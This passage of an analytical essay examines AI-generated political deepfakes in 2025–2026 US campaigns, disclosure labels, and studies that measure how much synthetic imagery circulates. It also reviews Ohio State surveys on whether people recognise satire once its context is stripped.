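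Another difference is that the pope picture showed the man who posted it, while the arrest picture showed a woman whom the same government was prosecuting. Kushner said the arrest picture prejudiced the potential jury pool. Two defence lawyers who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about how much this mattered. Jeffrey Lichtman thought some people might read the woman's apparent fear as guilt, and said he would have used the picture as evidence that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby did not expect any judge to dismiss the charges over the picture, and considered the federal prosecution a much greater outrage. The case was still going in November 2026, when the defence argued that prosecutors had presented a line from the Bible as a threat, according to Burris's *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*.

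Levy Armstrong's objection would hold even if nobody believed the picture. In IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*, she calls it "so degrading" to appear as "some scared crying woman", and compares it to the disfiguring of enslaved people's bodies to frighten others. Viewers who knew the tears were fake could still enjoy the humiliation, and perhaps Dorr had such viewers in mind.

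### Schumer: real words, invented footage

On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a partial government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, posted a 30-second video of a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In it, he repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins. Schumer had said this about the shutdown to the news site Punchbowl News, which published the remark only as text. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) gives the rest of his answer, in which he explained that Democrats had prepared for health care to become the focal point and that Republicans had expected them to give in within a day or two.

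The video leaves that explanation out. It mixes the fake footage with real film of service members queuing at a food bank (Newsday, 2025), and a narrator concludes that "Democrats love it". Schumer was talking about his party's position in a negotiation, but the advert makes him seem pleased about the queue.

A small, transparent "AI GENERATED" notice appeared in the bottom right corner beside the committee's logo, and YouTube added its own label for altered or synthetic content. Farid thought the corner notice was not clear or obvious to people scrolling quickly. The notice also does not specify which part is artificial, so people who read it may wrongly conclude that Schumer never said the words.

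"These are Chuck Schumer's own words," the NRSC's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, told NPR, describing the video as a way for voters to "see and hear" his pride in the shutdown. She was defending the advert as accurate, which fits badly with any claim that it is satire, since a satirist asks the audience not to take the performance as a record. Her defence is also incomplete, because the committee supplied the repetition, the delivery and the grin, and pride comes across mostly through delivery. Schumer's office did not respond to NPR. Reporters from two right-leaning publications responded to the video on X, and both worried about where this would lead, even though they had seen the notice.

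Trump had posted a cruder fake of Schumer on the eve of the shutdown. In it, Schumer swears and complains that "nobody likes Democrats anymore", while Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, wears a cartoonish sombrero and moustache. NPR thought Trump's video was easy to spot as fake, although its words were invented and the NRSC's video used genuine ones. Judging the two only by whether their words are genuine would therefore favour the NRSC's video, which is more likely to be mistaken for a real recording.

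### Ossoff: absurd lines in a plausible mouth

Less than a month later, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking a Senate seat in Georgia, made up the words as well. Its video animated the official portrait of the sitting senator, Jon Ossoff, down to his lapel pin. The fake Ossoff begins, "I just voted to keep the government shut down," a reference to a real vote. He then shrugs off the harm to farmers by saying, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." He also dismisses people who receive food aid, because they don't attend his fundraisers in New York and California.

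These lines are obvious mockery on the page, but not everyone who watched the video took them that way. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), the columnist Patricia Murphy describes a call from a friend who had seen the video and was incredulous that Ossoff would say such things. This is a single secondhand anecdote. Murphy thought the picture looked real enough, and the words were so over the top, that viewers could not be sure. Poe's law fits this case well, because somebody who already thinks of Ossoff as a rich man's senator may find the farm line outrageous but not unlikely.

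The video had a small AI disclaimer, but phone users could see it only by opening the video full screen and then tapping again to remove the caption that covered it. Most people watch such videos in the feed, where no disclosure was visible.

Collins's campaign did not defend its video as humour either. A spokesman said the campaign would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics" and would reach voters past a lopsided press. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution then asked the leading Senate candidates to promise not to use deepfakes that fabricate opponents' words or actions to mislead voters. Only Ossoff agreed outright, according to the newspaper's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025). An Ossoff aide said only candidates who doubted they could win on their own would need such a video. The Collins campaign promised to keep using "all methods permissible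 under the law", and joked that the real "deep fake notion" was the idea of Ossoff as anything but a far-left lackey. Derek Dooley, a rival Republican, mocked the video as a distraction.

Two Georgia legislators who had endorsed Collins, Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, had earlier used a realistic deepfake with a spoken disclosure. In 2024 they played colleagues a clip in which Colton Moore, a state senator, appeared to endorse their bill against deceptive campaign deepfakes, though he actually opposed the bill. The fake Moore then warned listeners that if AI could make Colton Moore say this, it could do the same to them. Because the disclosure is part of the speech, viewers don't have to look for a label in the corner, and anyone who wanted to remove the disclosure would have to cut the clip. An attack advert could include a similar disclosure, though this would weaken the attack somewhat.

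### Talarico: a lifelike man in an unlikely scene

In Texas, opponents of the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico used both methods. In March 2026 the NRSC published an 85-second video in which a synthetic Talarico reads the real Talarico's old posts about race, religion and transgender people. Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, noted that the synthetic Talarico also praises the posts, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching", and that there is no evidence the real Talarico said anything of the kind. A source close to the committee repeated the defence that these were the candidate's "real words" but had no comment on the added remarks. The narrator calls the performance a "dramatic reading", which hints that it is staged. An "AI GENERATED" notice stayed on screen for almost the whole video, but it was so small and faint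 that Farid, who examines such footage professionally, missed it on first viewing.

In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity released an unmistakably comic advert about Talarico. It puts him in the dress and apron that Julie Andrews wore in *The Sound of Music* and has him sing a parody of "My Favorite Things" that includes the words "changing the gender of all your offspring". The group bought television time in Texas for the 15-second video. It never shows an AI disclaimer, according to Them's *Republicans run bizarre AI deepfake ad showing James Talarico singing*.

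The face is lifelike, but most viewers can tell from the costume and the song that they are watching a parody. They could still be misled about Talarico's politics. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, checked the lyrics against the record. In 2023 Talarico had spoken of loving "the trans children who showed up" at the state capitol to speak for themselves. In an interview on 8 June 2026 he said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Viewers who know that the footage is synthetic and the song is a joke may reasonably assume that the joke exaggerates his real position, but his position was roughly the reverse.

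The group did not answer Tuquero's questions. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, said opponents who could not rely on facts were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI". The advert was one of six that the group posted over several days. Meta's records show that the six appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times in total. Responding to the adverts risked adding to that number. *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) describes how candidates must choose between giving an AI attack attention and ignoring it while some voters believe it.

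| Image | Words | Signs that it is synthetic | Signs that it is a joke | Publisher's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Armstrong's arrest | A real arrest; invented tears | None | None | "The memes will continue" |
| Schumer on the shutdown | Real, from a print interview | Small corner notice; YouTube label | Repeated line and exaggerated grin | His "own words" |
| Ossoff on the shutdown | Invented, around a real vote | Small notice, covered on phones | Absurd lines | New tactics, within the law |
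| Talarico's song | Invented | No notice; an unlikely scene | Costume and parody lyrics | No answer to fact-checkers |

### A "satire" notice, and the Democrats' fakes

In the Republican Senate primary in Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign used AI to show his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing happily with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. Small print at the end disclosed that "certain video" was AI "satire that does not represent real events". Few notices tell viewers both that a video is AI-generated and that it is satire, as this one does. But it appears after the dancing, and "certain" doesn't specify which scenes are fake. Cornyn's campaign showed another rival, Wesley Hunt, holding a Pomeranian in invented scenes to suggest that he was a show dog, and included no AI notice. The dog makes the insult clear enough, but a still of a congressman holding a small dog would look ordinary.

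Democrats have made such material too. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. The video humiliates its subjects as the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong did, but it is much easier to recognise as invented. Everyone would have heard if agents had arrested the president's cabinet, whereas Levy Armstrong really was in handcuffs that morning and only her expression was false. Dale considers much of Newsom's AI content "clearly fake and satirical". Such content could seem less clearly fake if events made it plausible, as happened with Higgins's pictures in a week when Trump's arrest seemed likely.

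Crockett's own Senate campaign ran an advert that showed her standing before an enormous crowd. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that she used AI to inflate the crowd's size, and Dale says that her campaign would not answer directly when Texas journalists asked. An inflated crowd flatters the candidate and ridicules nobody, so it cannot be defended as satire. The advert is probably what Daepp and colleagues call an auth fake, meaning promotional content that hides its use of AI.

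Other Democrats used images closer to newspaper cartoons. Harry Dunn, running for Congress in Maryland, included a brief shot of men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC", a pro-Israel lobbying group, throwing golden basketballs into a fairground game. Cropping is unlikely to remove the labels because they are on the figures, and the men are generic, so nobody can mistake the shot for something a real person did.

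### The midterm campaign

By October 2026 such adverts were common. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 that used AI-generated material, most of which did not tell voters so. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. The multiple is so large because campaigns spent very little promoting such adverts in 2024, which the figures imply was no more than about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the 2026 adverts.

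These totals cover adverts that use AI, whether or not they deceive, so one with a single cartoonish shot can count alongside a full impersonation. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a more specific finding from The New York Times, that AI let Republicans place opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Republicans also did this to each other. In a Kentucky primary, an advert showed the congressman Thomas Massie in a "throuple", a romance between three people, dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar. The romance is a joke, but three members of Congress could plausibly have dinner together, so someone could take a single frame of that scene as evidence of a friendship.

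*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists attack adverts from October that also vary in plausibility. They show defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Nobody is likely to think a candidate owns the board game, but viewers could take the dinners as real because candidates do go to expensive dinners.

Few of these adverts were illegal. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal law regulates AI in political advertising. The Texas law against deceptive deepfake videos applies only in the last 30 days before an election. In the race for lieutenant governor of Texas, the Democrat Vikki Goodwin filed a police report accusing the Republican Dan Patrick of breaking that law. Patrick denied any wrongdoing, but the adverts came down.

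Talarico won, despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Javaid (2026) draws a general conclusion in the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. An election result is weak support for that conclusion, because Republicans lost heavily across the country and the adverts may have lost or gained Talarico some votes without changing the outcome. His victory also doesn't show that viewers understood the adverts, since people can believe a false quotation and still vote for the candidate.

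### Does humour excuse the format?

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, praised the White House's social media team for its methods. He told Huamani that people who spend their lives online will see such an image and "instantly recognize it as a meme", while "your grandparents" may not understand it and, because it looks real, will ask their children or grandchildren about it. He saw a fierce reaction as a benefit because it spreads the post. Henry was in effect conceding that some viewers will be misled, and treating their confusion as useful publicity. His argument also depends on the grandparents asking, since those who don't will go on thinking that Levy Armstrong sobbed.

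A joke can excuse a false statement when the audience can tell that nobody means the statement seriously. This excuses the pope picture and mostly excuses Talarico's song, but not the arrest picture, where it is hard to find any joke apart from the falsehood. Satire exaggerates something about its target, and by every account from the scene Levy Armstrong was composed, so there were no tears to exaggerate. EFF calls the post a use of technology to lie and rejects the idea that it was about "owning the libs", internet slang for annoying liberals. EFF's description of the picture seems right, even if its makers found something funny in it.

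The adverts could have made their points without realistic footage. Farid pointed out that the NRSC could have shown a photograph of Schumer with the quotation printed over it, as campaigns often do. Voters would have learned the same fact without the impression of having watched him say it, but the NRSC evidently wanted that impression. In Collins's advert, an actor in a bad wig could have delivered the farm line. That might have been funnier, but Murphy's friend would not have telephoned. Realistic footage is easiest to justify for Talarico's song, because a film parody needs somebody to sing, though even there a drawn Talarico would do.

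Campaigners can reply that adverts have caricatured opponents for decades, using ominous music, unflattering photographs and actors. Much of the AI material does the same thing more cheaply. In Georgia, Brad Raffensperger, a Republican candidate for governor, showed his rivals fighting with padded poles. Another candidate, Burt Jones, showed an opponent inflating a hot-air balloon with his breath. These are caricatures, and the use of software to make them is not in itself a reason to object.

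The reply is much weaker for realistic speech. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Tuquero that such falsehoods once required a full film studio and were still easy to detect as fake. An old-fashioned caricature was obviously an artist's work, but viewers of the Schumer and Ossoff videos have to rely on a notice that many will not see. In Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, the group's co-president Robert Weissman describes the notice on the March video of Talarico as more like "an admission of wrongdoing" than an effort at transparency. He infers an intent to deceive, which is difficult to prove, but a campaign that wanted viewers to read the notice could easily have made it larger.

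Still, the AI imagery in an attack can be less misleading than the quotation it illustrates. Talarico once compared the southern border to a porch that needs both a "giant welcome mat" and a door that locks. Critics, including Paxton, had often quoted only the part about the mat. Citizens for Sanity turned the shortened quotation into a synthetic scene in which Talarico unrolls a mat for a cheering crowd of tattooed men with guns. Most viewers will recognise the armed crowd as exaggeration, but they cannot tell from the scene that Talarico had also asked for a lock.

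## The 2025 Canadian election and other counts of what circulates

To measure how much synthetic material an ordinary user meets during a campaign, several research teams have collected election posts in bulk and used software to pick out the synthetic images. News reports and fact-checks of single fakes cannot show this. One of the most detailed counts comes from Canada, which held a federal election on 28 April 2025. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, gathered 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. They estimated how many of the images were synthetic, what each seemed meant to do and, for X, how many views they got.

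### How the Canadian researchers counted

The researchers searched X for election terms such as "carney" and "poilievre", the surnames of the Liberal and Conservative leaders. They left out retweets and, to limit spam, accounts with fewer than 100 followers. Their detector works on still images, so the count leaves out videos like those of Schumer and Talarico. They call any AI-generated image a deepfake, whether or not it shows a real person.

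The team trained the detector, an image classifier, on more than five million real and AI-made pictures. They compressed and cropped many of them and shifted their colours so that the detector would work on the degraded copies that circulate on social media.

It flagged 5.9% of the images, or 11,005 posts. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky, though Reddit supplied only 1,440 posts. A language model estimated each author's political leaning from their five most recent posts. By those estimates, 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts were synthetic, compared with 3.9% from left-leaning ones.

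Much of that gap comes from a difference between platforms. More than half of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where hardly anyone of any political leaning posted synthetic images. On X alone, the rates were 9.7% for the right and 6.5% for the left. On Bluesky, the left's rate was very slightly higher than the right's.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The team tested the detector on 1,057 real and 163 synthetic images from the same social media data, which people had verified using reverse image searches and metadata. It correctly recognised 99.2% of the real images but only 77.9% of the synthetic ones.

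These errors pull the 5.9% in opposite directions. If *p* is the true share of synthetic images, the detector should flag 0.779 of that share, plus 0.008 of everything else:

0.059 = 0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (0.059 − 0.008) / (0.779 − 0.008) ≈ 0.066

If the error rates in the test hold for the whole sample, about 6.6% of the images were synthetic, or roughly 12,300 posts. The detector would have caught 9,600 of them and missed 2,700, while wrongly flagging 1,400 real pictures. About one in eight flagged images would be real.

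Livernoche and colleagues say that their figure understates the true rate because the detector misses some fakes. The corrected share is indeed higher for the sample as a whole and for X, where it rises to about 9%. On Bluesky, the corrected share falls from 2.2% to 1.8%, because synthetic images were so rare there that false alarms would outnumber misses. More than a third of the Bluesky images that the detector flagged would be real.

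The answer also depends heavily on the 0.8%, which is based on about eight mistakes. A test of this size cannot quite rule out that the detector flags 1.4% of real images. At that rate, the two kinds of error would cancel out and 5.9% would be correct.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fit for Purpose?* that developers train and validate most detectors on laboratory data, which limits how well they work on political deepfakes from real platforms. The Canadian test partly avoids this problem because its images came from the posts under study. But someone first had to identify the 163 synthetic images, and fakes that a reverse image search could not trace may have been left out. The detector could therefore be missing more of the convincing fakes than the 77.9% figure suggests.

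### Seven categories, none of them satire

The researchers then gave each flagged image and its accompanying text to a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and writing together. The model sorted the posts into seven categories of "communicative intent", any of which could include satire.

| Category | Definition | Satire that could fall into it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Symbolic, metaphorical or satirical political content | A mild joke about a leader |
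| Defamatory | Mocks or attacks people or groups | A harsh joke about the same leader |
| Fabricated | Imitates realistic or news imagery | A deadpan spoof of a press photograph |
| Propaganda | Promotes leaders, parties or ideologies | A mock-heroic portrait, read as sincere |
| Conspiratorial | Suggests hidden control or corruption | A parody of a conspiracy theory |
| Hate | Targets identity groups | A joke at a group's expense |
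| Non-political | Artistic or unrelated to politics | A joke whose political point the model missed |

Benign and non-political images together made up 49.4% of those flagged, just under half, though the paper calls this "most". This figure is not an estimate of satire, because many of the non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays, and the benign ones included plain illustrations as well as jokes. Some satire may also have been classed as "defamatory", since the definition of that category begins with mockery, and much political satire consists of mockery. The published categories are therefore consistent with satire being a small part of the flagged images or most of them.

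A model also assigned the intent labels using only the post itself. Livernoche and colleagues say that the label describes the message a post implies, not its author's real motive. They checked the political labels of 200 authors by hand but report no similar check of the intent labels.

Because the model read each picture together with its text, it could give the same picture two labels. It would probably label Tarmac Tatler's helicopter photograph benign with "AI-made satire" in the caption, and fabricated when cropped and posted under a sentence in news style. Each label would fairly describe its post, but the totals would include one harmless image and one fake news photograph without showing that both began as the same joke.

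### Few views, with one exception

The team looked up view counts on X six months after the posts appeared. Synthetic images made up 7.9% of the posts but drew 0.5% of the views, so the average post flagged as synthetic got about one-seventeenth as many views as the average unflagged post. Images the researchers considered politically harmful accounted for 0.1% of all views.

This is partly because most of the people who posted many synthetic images had modest followings, while accounts with large followings posted few. Removal does not seem to explain it, since 13.8% of the flagged posts had disappeared after six months, compared with 13.0% of the others.

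Fabricated images were less common, but they drew more views than most of the political categories, trailing only benign and non-political images. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few credible fabrications rather than a large number of fakes. That seems right, though view counts do not show whether people believed the images. If any of these images were jokes, they were the kind that most needs a caption saying so.

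The 0.1% figure is also uncertain. A few posts can collect a large part of all views, so one popular fake that the detector missed could raise the figure noticeably. It leaves out anyone who saw a copy elsewhere, such as in a Facebook group.

### How much of the British material was satire

Human coders looked for satire in a study of the 2024 election campaigns in Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Anstead and Cammaerts (2025), in *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns*, set up dummy accounts on the main social media platforms. In each country, one account per platform followed prominent people on the right and another followed prominent people on the left. Research assistants at the London School of Economics checked the feeds daily for around six weeks and saved any visual misinformation they found, 402 items in all.

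The coders classed 52.2% of the 161 British items as broadly satirical or humorous, compared with 41.8% in the United States, 16.7% in Belgium and 11.8% in France. The Belgian figure is based on only 24 items, four of which were classed this way.

The British number is a share of what the assistants had already picked out as misinformation, under a definition wide enough to include jokes. Only 41% of the British items were AI-generated, while 49% were images doctored by more ordinary means, and the report does not give the satirical share of the AI material. The number therefore does not show that half of Britain's political deepfakes were jokes. The assistants did not count the genuine images in the feeds, so nobody can work out from this study how common either fakes or satire were.

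Across the four countries, coders classed 65% of the items from the left-facing feeds as satire, compared with 29% of those from the right-facing feeds. The dummy accounts never liked or shared anything, so their feeds only partly imitated a real user's, and Anstead and Cammaerts do not claim that their sample is representative.

The coders also judged each item's credibility, and rated 76% of the British material "not credible", meaning that even a very inattentive user was unlikely to take it for real. A typical piece of satire was a video of Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, playing Minecraft. These ratings are informed guesses about viewers, made by people who knew they were looking at misinformation. In the American sample, the AI-generated items were more credible than the rest.

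Anstead and Cammaerts do not find the low ratings reassuring. In *Seeing is believing?* (2025), their own summary of the study, they discuss a synthetic picture of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a rainbow hijab. Hardly anyone would mistake it for a photograph, but they argue that it still sends a clear signal about race and sexuality, and that such pictures help extreme networks find and mobilise supporters. The claim about networks is plausible but not a finding, because the study counted images and did not follow any network as it formed. The picture does show how little the credibility rating covers, since a viewer can be certain that it is synthetic and have no idea whether the person who posted it was joking.

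### Twelve per cent, or perhaps six

*Synthetic Politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of AI-generated images on X for the 2024 US presidential election at about 12%, twice the Canadian rate. An earlier version, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, gives the figure as 12.33% and describes the method. The researchers took about 2.5 million images from election posts between July and September 2024 and asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, for a yes-or-no answer on whether each was AI-generated. It gave a usable answer for about 90% of the images.

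GPT-4o did very well in the initial test, but that test was easier than the real task. The synthetic pictures came from places such as Midjourney's website and a Reddit forum for DALL-E, another image generator, the real ones came from a general collection of web images, and none were election posts.

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) report a later check on real material. They cite a false positive rate of 6.5% and a false negative rate of 1.6%, from human validation of 2,000 images. The effect on the 12% depends on what the 6.5% is a share of. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 6.5% of all real images, the Canadian formula gives (0.1233 − 0.065) / (0.984 − 0.065), or about 6.3%, very close to the corrected Canadian figure. If instead 6.5% of the images it flagged were real, the share stays near 12%. The description of the check doesn't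 make clear which is meant, so the apparent difference between the two countries may be due only to different rates of false positives.

Chen and colleagues did not sort the images by purpose, so their count does not show how many were jokes. They found that about 10% of the people who shared AI images posted 80% of them. Among the 128 most influential of these sharers, 64 were right-leaning, 24 were left-leaning and the other 40 had no clear affiliation.

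Instagram had a lower rate. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues classed 5.2% of 239,526 election images from April to August 2024 as AI-generated. They also recorded whether each image was a meme. That category is closer to satire than anything in the American count for X, although many memes are sincere. About 10% of the images were memes, and 15.3% of those were synthetic. One of their examples shows Trump in a religious robe with a rainbow tongue and an orange gun. They consider it satire but add that its position is unclear without text.

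Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 104,562 images that American candidates posted between 2023 and 2025. Their detector, a smaller OpenAI model, flagged 6.1% of them. The researchers then checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no AI disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them.

Some of the 505 posts may have had nothing to disclose, because the detector sometimes flags real images. When the researchers tried it on 340 images from the earlier American study, half of them labelled as AI-made, it flagged about one in ten of those labelled real. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 6.1% of the campaign images even if no candidate had used AI. Its false alarm rate for campaign images must therefore be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

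### Why the studies seem to disagree about reach

In Canada, synthetic images got far fewer views than other images, but a study of X's Community Notes seems to have found the opposite. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts from 2023 and 2024 with notes explaining why the posts were misleading. Using the notes, a language model classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as containing AI-generated material.

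The AI-generated posts received on average 40% more views and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. Some of this gap reflects differences in subject, format and author. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the AI posts still had 12% more views, 19% more likes and 16% more reposts.

The two results are compatible because the samples differ. Livernoche and colleagues collected every election image that matched their search, including thousands that almost nobody saw. A post enters the Community Notes data only after someone has noticed it and written a note, and enough other users have rated the note helpful. The AI posts that met these conditions averaged 2.8 million views. An earlier Community Notes study, *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024), found 556 posts with over 1.5 billion views in total, a similar average of 2.7 million per post.

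Suppose people post 1,000 synthetic pictures, of which 990 get 100 views each and ten get a million each. A researcher who collects all of them will correctly report that a typical picture in the sample reaches hardly anyone. A researcher who collects only those with a correction may get just the ten, and would then be correct to report that a typical picture in that sample gets a million views.

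The studies also used different comparison groups. The Canadian team compared synthetic images with all other election images, whereas Drolsbach and colleagues compared AI-generated posts with other misleading posts that had also attracted a note. An AI picture could easily draw more engagement than a misleading health claim but less than a party leader's campaign photograph. The Instagram results fit this explanation. AI-generated images drew fewer likes and comments than election images in general, but combining AI with a meme brought some extra engagement.

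| Study | What the researchers collected | Synthetic share | What they can say about satire | Views or engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livernoche and colleagues | Election images on three platforms, Canada 2025 | 5.9% flagged | Split between "benign" and other categories | Far fewer views than other images |
| Anstead and Cammaerts | Misinformation in dummy accounts' feeds, 2024 | 41% of the British items | 52.2% of the British items, AI or not | Not measured |
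| Chen and colleagues | Election images on X, US 2024 | 12.3% flagged | Nothing | No comparison with other images |
| Chang and colleagues | Election images on Instagram, US 2024 | 5.2% | Memes only | Less engagement, except as memes |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Posts with a helpful Community Note, 2023–24 | 7.3% | A topic label that competes with "politics" | More views than other misleading posts |

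Drolsbach and colleagues also found that entertainment was the main topic of 19% of AI-generated misinformation, against 10% of other misleading posts, and that 77% of it rated low for believability, against 62%. This suggests that many of the posts were jokes or spectacles and not serious attempts to deceive. But a language model assigned the ratings after the researchers had told it that every post was misleading, and ordinary viewers don't get that warning. The model could also choose only one main topic from a list that included both "politics" and "satire", so a joke about a president could be counted under only one of them.

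In Canada, realistic fabrications drew more views than most political fakes, but in the Community Notes data the more believable posts drew fewer views and likes. The studies again compare different things. The Canadian category covers pictures that imitate photographs or news, while the believability rating covers a whole post, including any written claim. A crude picture with credible text could therefore rate higher than a realistic picture of something absurd.

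### The jokes that nobody followed

None of these researchers measured how often a joke loses its cues as people copy it. They counted each post separately and did not record when one was a copy of another. The Canadian team excluded retweets, which keep the original name and caption attached. Re-uploads and screenshots could stay in the sample, but as separate posts with no link to their source.

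To measure the loss, a researcher would start with synthetic jokes that their makers had marked as jokes, then find later copies by matching the pictures, including crops and single frames from videos. For each copy, the researcher would record whether the caption, account name and label had survived, and how many views it got. The Canadian data might allow a small version of this, since a researcher could look for repeated pictures among the 11,005 flagged posts and compare the words around them. But six days is a short time for a joke to spread, and the data cover only three public platforms. They would not include a screenshot of the minister's helicopter sent to a family group chat.

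## The Ohio State studies of whether people recognise satire

Counts of posts and views do not measure what viewers understood. In 2019 three communication researchers at Ohio State University, R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, reported on whether Americans believed claims that had begun as jokes. The jokes were written news parodies, made without AI, from The Onion and The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site. But the argument that followed was about context stripping. The Bee's editor complained that the researchers had removed everything that made the stories jokes before asking people about them.

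### 120 falsehoods

Every two weeks during the six-month survey, the researchers picked ten of the most shared false political stories on social media, 120 in all. Some were satirical and others were meant to mislead. According to Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*, a representative group of over 800 Americans marked each claim as true or false and said how confident they were. The researchers then calculated what share of Democrats and of Republicans had called each claim "definitely true".

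Ohio State News' *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) evidently describes the same project. Participants judged 20 statements each fortnight, including ten based on true stories. It gives the number of participants as 1,204. This lower figure may leave out people who missed some rounds, but that is a guess.

Twenty-three of the falsehoods came from the Bee and nine from The Onion. For each of eight Bee items, at least 15% of Republican respondents were certain that the claim was true. One of the most widely believed came from a series of invented quotations attributed to the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar. Another claimed that Senator Bernie Sanders had criticised a billionaire for paying off the student debts of Morehouse College graduates. Democrats believed The Onion's items more often than Republicans did, though less readily than Republicans believed the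 Bee's. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

*Babylon Bee fires back at profs pushing satire ‘flagging’ system*, from Campus Reform, a conservative outlet that covers universities, reports that 19% to 28% of Republicans were certain the Bee's stories were true, compared with 12% to 14% of Democrats for The Onion's. The Republican range can describe only the Bee's most believed stories, since 15 of its 23 stayed below 15%. Even for the most believed story, about seven in ten Republicans were not certain it was true. But the measure excludes people who thought a claim was probably true, so the number who believed it to some degree was presumably higher.

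The researchers concluded that members of both parties "failed to recognize that The Babylon Bee is satire", which can only be true of people who had seen the Bee.

### What the respondents saw

Kyle Mann, the Bee's editor in chief, called the survey "horrible". PJ Media (2019), a conservative site that wrongly says Snopes carried out the survey, quotes his objection that the researchers had paraphrased the Bee's stories. Mann wrote that "the framing is everything" and that readers normally see a story with the site's name, its tagline, "a goofy photoshop" and a headline written to set up a punchline.

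An opinion column in the Washington Examiner (2019) set three of the Bee's headlines beside the statements that respondents judged.

| Babylon Bee headline | Statement in the survey | What the rewording removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Nation Awaits Apology From Media That Pushed Fake News Story For Two Years" | Most Americans believe that major media companies should apologise for pushing the story of collusion between Trump and Russia | The picture of a whole nation waiting |
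| Omar: "If Israel Is So Innocent, Then Why Do They Insist On Being Jews?" | Omar said that being Jewish is an inherently hostile act, especially for people in Israel | The absurd question |
| CNN: "God Allowed The Mueller Report To Test Our Unshakable Faith In Collusion" | The CNN presenter Anderson Cooper said that no evidence would change his belief in collusion | God, and the religious language |

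Respondents judged claims "based on" the stories, presented as bare statements without the articles, the pictures or the name of the site. The column and PJ Media both take the Bee's side, but the researchers' own descriptions match their accounts of this.

Some rewordings distorted the satire more than others. The Omar statement keeps the offensive opinion but drops the nonsense that marks the original as a joke. The statement about an apology barely resembles the Bee's claim, and a respondent could agree with it from a general impression of public opinion. Mann made a similar point about five of the Bee's pieces, saying that three or four exaggerated things "those people actually believe", so a plain paraphrase would naturally sound credible.

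The survey therefore cannot show how many readers mistake a Bee article for news. A respondent who answered "definitely true" might have read the article and missed the joke, heard the claim from somebody who had, or found it plausible without ever having come across it. The researchers could have estimated how many were in the last group by including equally plausible claims that nobody had published.

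Yet the same weakness makes the survey more useful for thinking about copied jokes. People who hear about a Bee story from a friend, or read a summary of it in a comment, get roughly what the respondents got. If people were asked whether a transport minister had travelled by helicopter to look at some potholes, without being shown Tarmac Tatler's picture and its road sign with the date 2094, plenty might say yes, and it would be odd to accuse them of failing to spot satire. The survey is rough evidence of what people believe once the joke has gone, but almost no evidence of how they respond to satire in its original setting. When the columnist David French called a Bee story that Snopes had fact-checked "obvious satire. Obvious", he may well have been right about the story as published, even if many people would believe a one-line summary of it.

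### Why party matters

Republicans believed the Bee's claims more often than Democrats did, and Democrats more often believed The Onion's. In the published examples, the Bee mocks Democrats and journalists, while The Onion mocks members of Trump's administration. Each party was therefore mostly believing bad things about its opponents, so these results do not compare the two parties' sense of humour.

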